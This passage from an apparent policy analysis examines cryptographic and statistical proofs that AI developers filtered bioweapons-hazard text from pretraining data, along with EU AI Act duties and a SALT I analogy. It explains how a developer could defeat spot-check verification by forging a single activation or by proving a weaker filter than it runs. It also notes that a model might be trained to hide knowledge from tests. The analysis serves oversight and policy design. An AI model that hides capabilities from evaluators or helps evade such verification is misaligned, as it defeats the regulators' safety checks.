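Quantisation converts a model's numbers to the limited-size whole numbers that a proof needs, and proving a model without it would be impractical. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* estimates that proving the matrix products in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token, would take 33.9 hours with floating-point numbers. With 16-bit whole numbers it took 95 seconds, which is about 1,280 times faster. The floating-point figure is extrapolated from a small part of each matrix, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

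The per-token figures used so far already include this saving, because the provers all quantise their models. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers saves little more proving time, although it reduces the compute needed for ordinary inference. A proof needs about the same number of operations and lookups at either precision, as long as the results fit in the proof system's field. For three sizes of GPT-2, changing the precision between 8 and 16 bits hardly changed the proving time. Shrinking two lookup tables from 65,536 entries to 256 also made almost no difference (102.65 and 104.75 seconds). Enlarging them to 24 bits, or 16.8 million entries, raised the time to 265.54 seconds.

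However, lower precision can seriously damage a model's quality. In most of the nine models tested, 8-bit activations (the values passed between layers) raised perplexity more than tenfold, while 8-bit weights usually raised it by less than a fifth. Small tables caused some of the worst failures. One normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B takes inputs between 0 and about 65,461. With a 65,536-entry table, the entries were about 1 apart, so 66% of the inputs were rounded to zero and the model's perplexity rose by a factor of more than 1,000. Using a 24-bit table for this step alone fixed the problem.

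A developer should therefore use about 16 bits and test the quantised classifier's recall at the threshold the filter will use. Perplexity is only a rough guide to recall, because a small shift in scores can change the decision just for documents close to the threshold.

Distillation would save more compute. The developer would run a strong classifier on a sample of the corpus, train a small classifier to reproduce its labels, and then prove only that the small one ran. Labelling 10 million documents with a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 160 GPU-hours. The small model could learn from real web pages, which avoids the mismatch that Chen and colleagues blamed for their disappointing result with synthetic text.

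Rathi and Radford built their medical classifier along these lines, from a pair of 61-million-parameter models. Together they are about the size of the smallest model in *zkLLMPoT*, whose proof took 0.031 seconds per token. At that rate, proving the classifier ran on the whole corpus would take 4.3 million GPU-hours, a twelfth of zkLLM's total for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving it ran on a sample of 189,000 documents would take about 2,000 GPU-hours.

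The developer could distil the filter further, into a fastText classifier, which would take microseconds per token to prove. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much recall a hazard filter would lose. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that the loss could matter, since even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. The small model would also learn the large one's mistakes, and would make new ones on kinds of text missing from the labelled sample, such as other languages. A proof would cover only the small model, so the large one's reputation shouldn't count in its favour.

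### Statistical proofs of inference

Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with spot checks inside the model. The prover runs the classifier and commits to its activations. The verifier picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input. At each layer, the prover opens one activation, along with the activations and weights used to compute it, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

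For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the model on the same card. Checking took about 12 milliseconds. The committed tables have 64 rows each, which suggests that the input was 64 tokens long and that committing took about 0.09 milliseconds per token. At that rate, committing to the activations for the whole corpus would take about 12,600 GPU-hours, slightly less than the training run took.

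The openings are large, at 3.4 megabytes per run, or 1.4 petabytes for 410 million documents. They also expose weights and activations, so the method is not zero-knowledge. Activations can reveal a good deal about a document, and if a developer wants to keep its filter secret, each opening would reveal part of it.

The security depends on an assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation. If two models give clearly different outputs, their internal activations should also differ in so many places that a random path will expose the difference. Their experiments support this assumption for the case where a provider secretly runs a cheaper model. The activations of the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B differed measurably on every path they tested. They also tried to forge activations in three ways, and no forgery passed in millions of checks.

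A developer can cheat by changing only one number. Suppose a document's final score is the sum of 4,096 activations times their weights, and comes to +3, where anything above 0 means removal. The developer takes one activation with a weight of 0.5 and changes it from 2 to −5. This lowers the score by 3.5, to −0.5, and the document passes. The check on the output still succeeds, because the weighted activations, including the false one, add up to the false score. Only a path through that activation reveals the change, and a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of going through it.

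Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit for any scheme that checks a single path, and leave full security for language models as an open problem. They also state that their analysis extends to arbitrary cheating when a model has only two possible outputs, as a hazard filter would seem to, since a cheat can then only flip the answer. This claim looks too strong, because flipping the answer is all the developer wants to do, and the one-number forgery works just as well with two outputs. Limiting the size of activations would make the forgery harder, because the developer would have to spread the change over more numbers.

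The effect on an audit depends on how many documents the verifier checks. If the developer forged one number in each of 10,000 documents and the verifier checked one path in each of the 410 million documents, it would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one forgery. If it checked one path in each of 189,000 sampled documents, the sample would contain about 4.6 forgeries, and the chance of catching any would be 0.1%. Sampling therefore works badly with this proof, although it works well with full proofs. To have a 99% chance of catching the forgery in a single document, the verifier would need to check about 19,000 paths, and the openings would be enormous.

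### A minimum recall for the committed filter

None of these methods shows that the filter is any good. A separate quality floor requires the developer to prove once that its committed filter reaches a set recall on the verifier's test set.

*zkLLMPoT* supplies the procedure, though it was designed for trained language models. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them, and then proves the model's score. For a filter, the developer would also commit to the threshold and prove that at least, say, 950 of 1,000 hazard documents scored above it. The developer could keep the individual scores secret.

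The proof covers only the test set, so its cost doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Proving that a large classifier ran on 1,000 hazard documents and 1,000 harmless ones of average length would take between 6 and 264 GPU-hours, or at most about $800.

A test of this size measures recall fairly well. A filter with a true recall of 90% has practically no chance of catching at least 950 out of 1,000, but one with 94% would do so about one time in ten. The harmless documents check that the filter doesn't reach its recall by flagging everything. A developer wouldn't want to run a filter that flags everything, but without harmless test documents it could commit to one that flags anything resembling a test paper and ignores the rest of the web.

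Keeping the test set useful is harder than paying for the proof. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer has to see the test texts to make the proof, so the verifier gives away part of its collection at each audit, and the developer could tune its next filter to those texts. Handing over weapons-related texts is also a hazard. The verifier could draw fresh documents from a larger pool each time. Alternatively, both sides could load their secrets into a TEE, which would run the filter on the test set and report only the recall. This would again require trusting chip makers, but only for one short run, which could take place at a neutral site.

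The test documents should also resemble the corpus, and a collection of journal papers doesn't. The verifier could instead supply its own strong classifier, revealing it only after the developer has committed to the corpus. The developer would then run the classifier on a random sample of the retained documents and prove how many it flags. This measures what got through, whatever filter the developer used.

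False alarms limit how much the verifier can learn this way. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, a sample of 189,000 produces about 1,890 false alarms. A corpus in which one document in 1,000 is hazard text would add at most 189 correct flags. That is over four times the random variation in the false alarms, but the verifier could detect it only if it knew the false-alarm rate on this corpus very precisely. Experts could read the flagged documents to identify the hazard text, if the developer agreed to show them.

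### Testing the trained model

Filtering is meant to produce a model that lacks certain knowledge, so the verifier could test the model for that knowledge directly. The procedure from *zkLLMPoT* works without changes, with questions as the test texts. O'Brien and colleagues kept 868 biology questions. If these average 150 tokens, proving one pass over them would take about 14 GPU-hours at zkLLM's speed, for a model of up to 13 billion parameters. The test also catches training on a secret folder of virology papers, which a filter proof can't, because a model trained on them should score higher.

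The public questions are unsuitable for this because a developer could train its model to get them wrong. Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions as a private test, but a score of 35% on that many questions has a standard error of 4.3 points. The blocklist lowered O'Brien and colleagues' score by 7.6 points, which would be less than two standard errors on such a test. A verifier would need several hundred private questions and would have to replace them as developers saw them.

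A low score is also ambiguous. The model may be too small to have learned much biology, as Anthropic's unfiltered test model seems to have been. Or the developer may have trained on everything and then taught the model to hide what it knows, in which case a little further training could bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, so the verifier could demand the same test. At the speeds reported for VeriLoRA, proving all the steps would take 340 to 690 GPU-hours, and probably more, because O'Brien and colleagues' steps covered about 30,000 tokens each. The test would take far less compute if the verifier could run the training on a copy of the model inside a TEE.

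The test can also fail a good filter if the filter removes instructions for making weapons but keeps the background science that the questions cover, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done in Anthropic's pipeline. The questions also don't measure what a model can do with a dangerous paper that a user pastes into the prompt.

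## Would having to supply a proof push developers towards weaker filters?

The worry that proofs would reward bad filters rests on four premises:

1. Someone demands proofs of filtering, or rewards developers who supply them.
2. A proof costs a lot compared with training the model.
3. Filters that are cheap to prove catch less hazard text.
4. Nothing else makes developers keep their filters strong.

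If all four hold, a developer will choose its filter by what the proof costs, and more hazard text will reach the model. As of late 2026 this is hypothetical, because nobody seems to demand such a proof yet.

### Does anyone ask for a proof?

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained, cleaned and filtered their training data. They have to give the details to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, only when it asks. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model counts as a systemic risk. Yet filtering matters most for downloadable models, because their developers can't monitor how people use them.

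All developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on removing illegal content, which mentions blacklists, keywords and classifiers. Developers must describe their measures in general terms but need not disclose trade secrets. The section's main examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and copyright infringement. A virology paper is legal to publish, so a developer could complete this section without mentioning a weapons filter. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether particular content went into the training data.

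*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) concludes that the documentation duty relies entirely on trust, and that officials would investigate only after someone reported an infringement. The same documents cover hazard filters, so the criticism applies to those filters too.

The *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it commit to appropriate safety measures, and the first example it lists is filtering training data. It illustrates this with data that could teach a model to misreport its own reasoning, not data about weapons. Signatories must describe their safety measures and the limitations of each to the AI Office, but they don't have to prove that they carried them out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in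 other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

Developers volunteer little about their filters. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the filters from its earlier GPT-4o model (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). In that statement, OpenAI didn't say what kind of filter it used, how much text the filter removed or how well it worked.

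Other technical reports are vaguer about weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes automated filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. *EngGPT2* (2026) has a section on filtering written to show compliance with the AI Act, but the section deals mainly with copyright. The model relies on whatever safety filtering its dataset suppliers had already done. Its developer could prove nothing about a hazard filter unless those suppliers handed over the filter.

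Stella Biderman, who heads the research group EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that companies hide their pretraining methods for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright. A zero-knowledge proof would help with competition, since it reveals neither the data nor the filter. But it could increase the copyright risk, because a commitment permanently fixes the corpus and a court could order the developer to show whether a particular novel is in it.

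Demand for proofs could still grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering an effective way to limit some undesired capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that measures of this kind are valuable only if they reduce risk reliably and demonstrably. A regulator who wanted developers to demonstrate that they had reduced risk might start with filters, because a developer can state exactly what a filter does.

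### Are proofs expensive, and are cheap ones worse?

The cost of a proof depends mostly on how much of the corpus it has to cover. Proving that a large language model filtered the whole corpus would cost more than training, but proving it for a random sample would cost a tiny fraction of a large developer's budget.

If the verifier accepts samples, a developer saves very little by switching to a weaker filter. Cost is likely to influence the choice only if the verifier requires full coverage, perhaps because it fears that a developer will hide a few hundred carefully chosen papers.

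There is little evidence that filters catch less when it is easier to prove they ran, since adding ModernBERT to the blocklist didn't make O'Brien and colleagues' models any more ignorant of dangerous biology. The blocklist may keep weapons knowledge out of a model as well as any filter that is harder to prove, at least on text with the usual scientific vocabulary.

Plenty of useless filters are quick to prove. Proving that a three-word blocklist ran takes nearly as long as proving that a 6,178-word one did. Proving time is therefore a poor guide to quality among word-based filters, and a verifier who knew only that a developer had used a blocklist couldn't tell a good list from a useless one.

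Outside ordinary text, a filter can be strong and still take very little work to prove. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences with and without viral proteins, which they identified by the species labels in public databases. A developer could prove that such a filter ran by looking up each sequence in a published list of permitted ones, which would take far less work than searching text. The paper's strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. Finding the relatives takes more computation, but someone could do it once for the whole database and publish the result.

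Filtering out viral data worked, at least until someone tried to undo its effects. As Maiwald and colleagues increased their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the models became better at predicting the effects of mutations. Models trained without viral data gained only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Web pages have no reliable labels like those that identify viral proteins, so a text filter has to work out what each page is about, which takes a lot of computation.

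### Four ways to respond

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 400 million documents, of which 4 million are hazard text. It uses a two-stage filter, and a regulator now requires a full proof that the filter ran. The developer could comply, shorten its blocklist, delete everything the blocklist flags, keep the strong filter but prove only that a weak one ran, or refuse.

The table uses invented recall and precision figures, loosely based on *Deep Ignorance*. The proving costs are the earlier estimates for O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, which is about the same size.

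| Choice | Documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Hazard documents kept | Recall | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the two-stage filter | 4.1 million (1.0%) | 0.4 million | 276,000 | 93% | $23,000–4.0 million |
| Use a shorter blocklist alone | 12 million (3.0%) | 8.6 million | 600,000 | 85% | $17,000–800,000 |
| Delete everything the full list flags | 34 million (8.5%) | 30.1 million | 80,000 | 98% | $17,000–800,000 |
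| Run the two-stage filter, prove a tiny blocklist | 4.5 million (1.1%) | 0.7 million | 216,000 | 95% | $17,000–800,000 |
| Refuse to prove | 4.1 million (1.0%) | 0.4 million | 276,000 | 93% | None |

#### Shortening the blocklist

A developer that uses only a blocklist saves almost no proving time by shortening it, but does keep more data. In the example, the short list keeps 21.5 million more harmless documents than the full list, and lets through more than seven times as many hazard documents. This would appeal to a developer who values its biology text and faces a verifier who checks only that some filter ran. Developers would be tempted to shorten the list even without proofs, but a proof could make the short list look respectable.

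With a two-stage filter, shortening the list does make the proof cheaper, because the expensive neural part covers documents that the list flags and the classifier then clears. Suppose the developer puts the same classifier behind the short list, and the classifier again catches 95% of the hazard documents it reads. The list now flags 12 million documents instead of 34 million, and the classifier clears 8.7 million instead of 29.9 million. By the high estimate, the neural part of the proof costs about $1 million instead of $3.4 million. The filter's recall falls from 93% to 81%, and the developer keeps about 770,000 hazard documents instead of 276,000.

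This is the clearest case of a proof requirement making a filter worse at removing hazardous text. The developer saves up to $2.4 million and keeps slightly more harmless text. If the commitment hides the list, the verifier can't see that the list has changed.

#### Deleting everything flagged

The developer can also drop the classifier and delete every flagged document. In the example, this raises recall to 98% and removes the need for a neural proof, but the developer loses 30 million harmless documents, many of them about biology and medicine.

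Developers may find a weaker filter tolerable. O'Brien and colleagues, who did not have to prove that their filter ran, chose the blocklist alone for the pretraining data of both their main filtered models. For one of these models, they replaced the documents deleted from the annealing data with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science similar. A developer could do the same and would need neural proofs only for the smaller annealing corpus.

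Developers can also restore access to some of the filtered biology. Filtered models can still use facts that a user puts into the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the operator of a closed model could let trusted customers search a database of sensitive papers. This would give a drug company much of what the filter removed, though a model that never learned the background may use the papers less well.

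This response suits a developer whose customers mostly want help with code or office work, but a company selling to hospitals would lose more. The Code also gives some weight to precision. One of its recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. Recitals explain the purpose of the commitments, so this one would be hard to enforce by itself.

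#### Proving less than the developer runs

The developer can keep its two-stage filter and commit to a separate, much weaker filter for the proof. The weak filter has to pass everything the developer wants to keep. The full blocklist won't work because it flags about 30 million documents that the classifier cleared, but a list of a few hundred very specific terms could. In the example, this list flags 1.5 million documents, of which 1.2 million are hazard text. The two-stage filter has already deleted most of the flagged documents, and the developer deletes the rest to make the proof valid.

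The developer loses little data, at most 300,000 more harmless documents. The extra deletions also remove about 60,000 hazard documents that the classifier had wrongly cleared. But the proof covers a filter with a recall of only 30%, and the verifier has to take the developer's word for any recall above that.

A developer that already cares about its filter for its own reasons would find this attractive because it could meet the requirement at low cost, keep its biology text and avoid adapting its classifier to whole-number arithmetic.

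#### Refusing

Developers can currently refuse to supply a proof at no cost. If a future rule carried the same maximum fine as the training summary rule, a developer with a turnover of $1 billion would risk about $30 million. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that fine is more than the highest estimate for proving that a blocklist ran ($25 million) and much less than the lowest for proving that a large language model ran as the filter ($117 million). Requiring the most expensive filter would therefore tempt some developers to pay the fine, although regulators can usually order corrections as well.

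Developers of downloadable models have a further reason to doubt that a proof is worth paying for, which is that attackers may be able to undo the filtering cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues restored what filtering had removed from their largest protein model for $47–79 of computing time. They estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. Both figures assume that the attacker has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert time. It would be less of an obstacle for an attacker who can download virology papers.

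A developer unwilling to pay for a proof could still publish a commitment to its corpus and filter before training. With ordinary hashes this would take minutes. A regulator could later ask for a proof on a sample, if it had reason to suspect the developer or once provers had become faster. The Code already requires signatories to keep their model documentation for ten years, and the commitment could be part of it. The copyright risk would remain, so a developer worried about lawsuits might refuse to publish even a commitment.

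### Would developers keep a strong filter that nobody checks?

A developer that proves it ran a weak filter can still run a strong one. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run would cost about $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour, so a developer that has spent millions on training has no financial reason to switch off such a filter, whatever it has to prove.

The example supports this reply. If the developer dropped the two-stage filter and relied on the tiny blocklist, it would save the $8,600 and regain only about 400,000 harmless documents, but it would keep 2.8 million hazard documents instead of 216,000. Most developers would presumably rather not do that. They already do some filtering without any proof requirement, so they have other motives, such as avoiding blame for an attack.

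However, maintaining the filter takes staff time on top of its running cost. People have to collect labelled examples, get experts to check them, retrain the classifier as the web changes and argue about which biology to remove. This work competes for staff with everything else a developer does. Once a regulator accepts proof that the tiny list ran, a manager who wants to cut this work can point out that the company already complies.

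A developer that runs a better filter alongside the tiny list would submit the same kind of proof as one that runs only the list, and both would pass. The verifier, customers and insurers couldn't tell the two developers apart, so the first would earn nothing extra from its better filter. Over time, everyone could come to treat the proved minimum as the standard for filtering.

Having to supply a proof might also discourage developers from improving their filters. Each new version of a proved filter needs a new commitment, perhaps a new test of its recall and, for a neural filter, more engineering work to adapt it to the prover. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss even though it didn't have to prove that they ran. That may have been sensible, but a developer that had built a prover around one filter would have even more reason to reuse it.

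European practice shows how a minimum might become the norm. The European Commission calls its training-data template a "common minimal baseline" and leaves anything further to the developer. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to have met its commitment on allocating responsibility if it follows a set list of arrangements. A filter proof would fit easily on such a list, and a developer that supplied one would have little legal reason to do more.

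Staff shortages add to this pressure. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. An overstretched office would welcome a proof that a computer can check in seconds, since judging a blocklist's quality takes biologists.

Other parts of the Code discourage weak filters. Its recitals recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. Signatories must report the limitations of their safety measures, so a developer that proved only that it ran a tiny blocklist ought to tell the AI Office that the proof covers nothing more. They also commit to making their measures robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, which a proof that a filter ran doesn't address. The effect of these provisions depends on whether the AI Office reads the reports closely and can recognise a good filter.

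Requiring a minimum recall for the proved filter would be more direct. A minimum of 90% would rule out both the tiny list in the example and the two-stage filter with the short blocklist, which reaches only 81%. A developer could still let its filter's recall fall from 95% to 90%, but that would do far less damage than a fall to 30%.

The floor on filter quality would have to rise as filters improve. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, and the same schedule might suit the floor.

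### Launchers and warheads

A well-known arms control agreement limited what each side could count and left out what mattered more. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement, part of SALT I, that limited their long-range nuclear missiles. Article I barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and Article III limited launchers on submarines. Under Article V, each side checked the other by its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could count missile silos reliably because a silo is a large hole in the ground that takes many months to build.

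The text put no limit on warheads, and Article IV let both sides modernise their missiles. By then the United States was fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Satellites can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 on submarines, which would have carried 1,710 warheads with one each. By the late 1970s, 550 land-based missiles had three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles had about ten each. Counting one warhead for each of the other launchers, the total was roughly 7,300. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and then put them on its own, often larger, missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs in 1969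 and 1970.

The American MIRV programme began before the agreement to limit launchers, so the dates don't suggest that the limit pushed the United States into MIRVs, as a proof requirement might push developers into weak filters. In *Making the MIRV* (1975), the political scientist Ted Greenwood traces the programme to the early 1960s and finds several motives for it, including getting past missile defences and covering more targets. The first American flight tests took place in 1968, before the talks had begun, and the agreement later allowed the programme to continue.

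The agreement did not limit MIRVs, partly because of verification. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed banning them, with inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet side rejected the inspections and offered a ban on production and deployment that would still have allowed testing. The United States couldn't have checked such a ban from outside. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, recounts this exchange in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985).

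But verification wasn't the only obstacle. Radar and other sensors can observe a missile test from a distance, so a ban on testing MIRVs would have been easier to check than a ban on deploying them. The Soviet Union, which hadn't yet tested any, didn't want to freeze an American lead, and many American officials wanted to keep that lead.

Later treaties included rules for counting what satellites couldn't see. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the US Senate, relied on flight tests instead of inspections. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, Article II counted every launcher of that type as having them, whatever was inside. Article V capped the number of such launchers. The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type.

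The START treaty of 1991 assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and limited the total. Inspectors could visit missile bases at short notice and look at the front of a missile to check that it carried no more than its assigned number. The treaty came into force in December 1994, more than 22 years after SALT I.

Even then, the counting rules missed some weapons. START counted a bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles as one warhead, though a B-2 can carry sixteen nuclear bombs. Negotiators chose this rule because bombers are slow and less suited to a surprise attack. But it gave countries that wanted more weapons under the same limit a reason to put them on bombers.

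A proof that some committed filter ran is like a launcher count, and the hazard text left in the corpus is like the warhead count. SALT I suggests that a rule can stay limited to what is easy to check for a long time, even when everyone involved knows that it leaves out the more important quantity.

The comparison with SALT I fails in several ways. Both governments wanted more warheads for their own sake, while developers have little use for hazard text and mainly want to keep the harmless biology near it. SALT I limited launchers directly, whereas a proof requirement makes better filters more expensive, so the pressure on a developer depends on prices, which are falling quickly. Developers also have to pay for their own proofs, whereas satellite inspection costs the inspected country nothing.

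Measuring the hidden quantity was also much harder for the superpowers. To count warheads, inspectors had to enter the other side's missile bases, and negotiating that access took two decades. Testing a filter's recall takes only a small proof on the verifier's own documents, which a regulator could ask for in its first rule.
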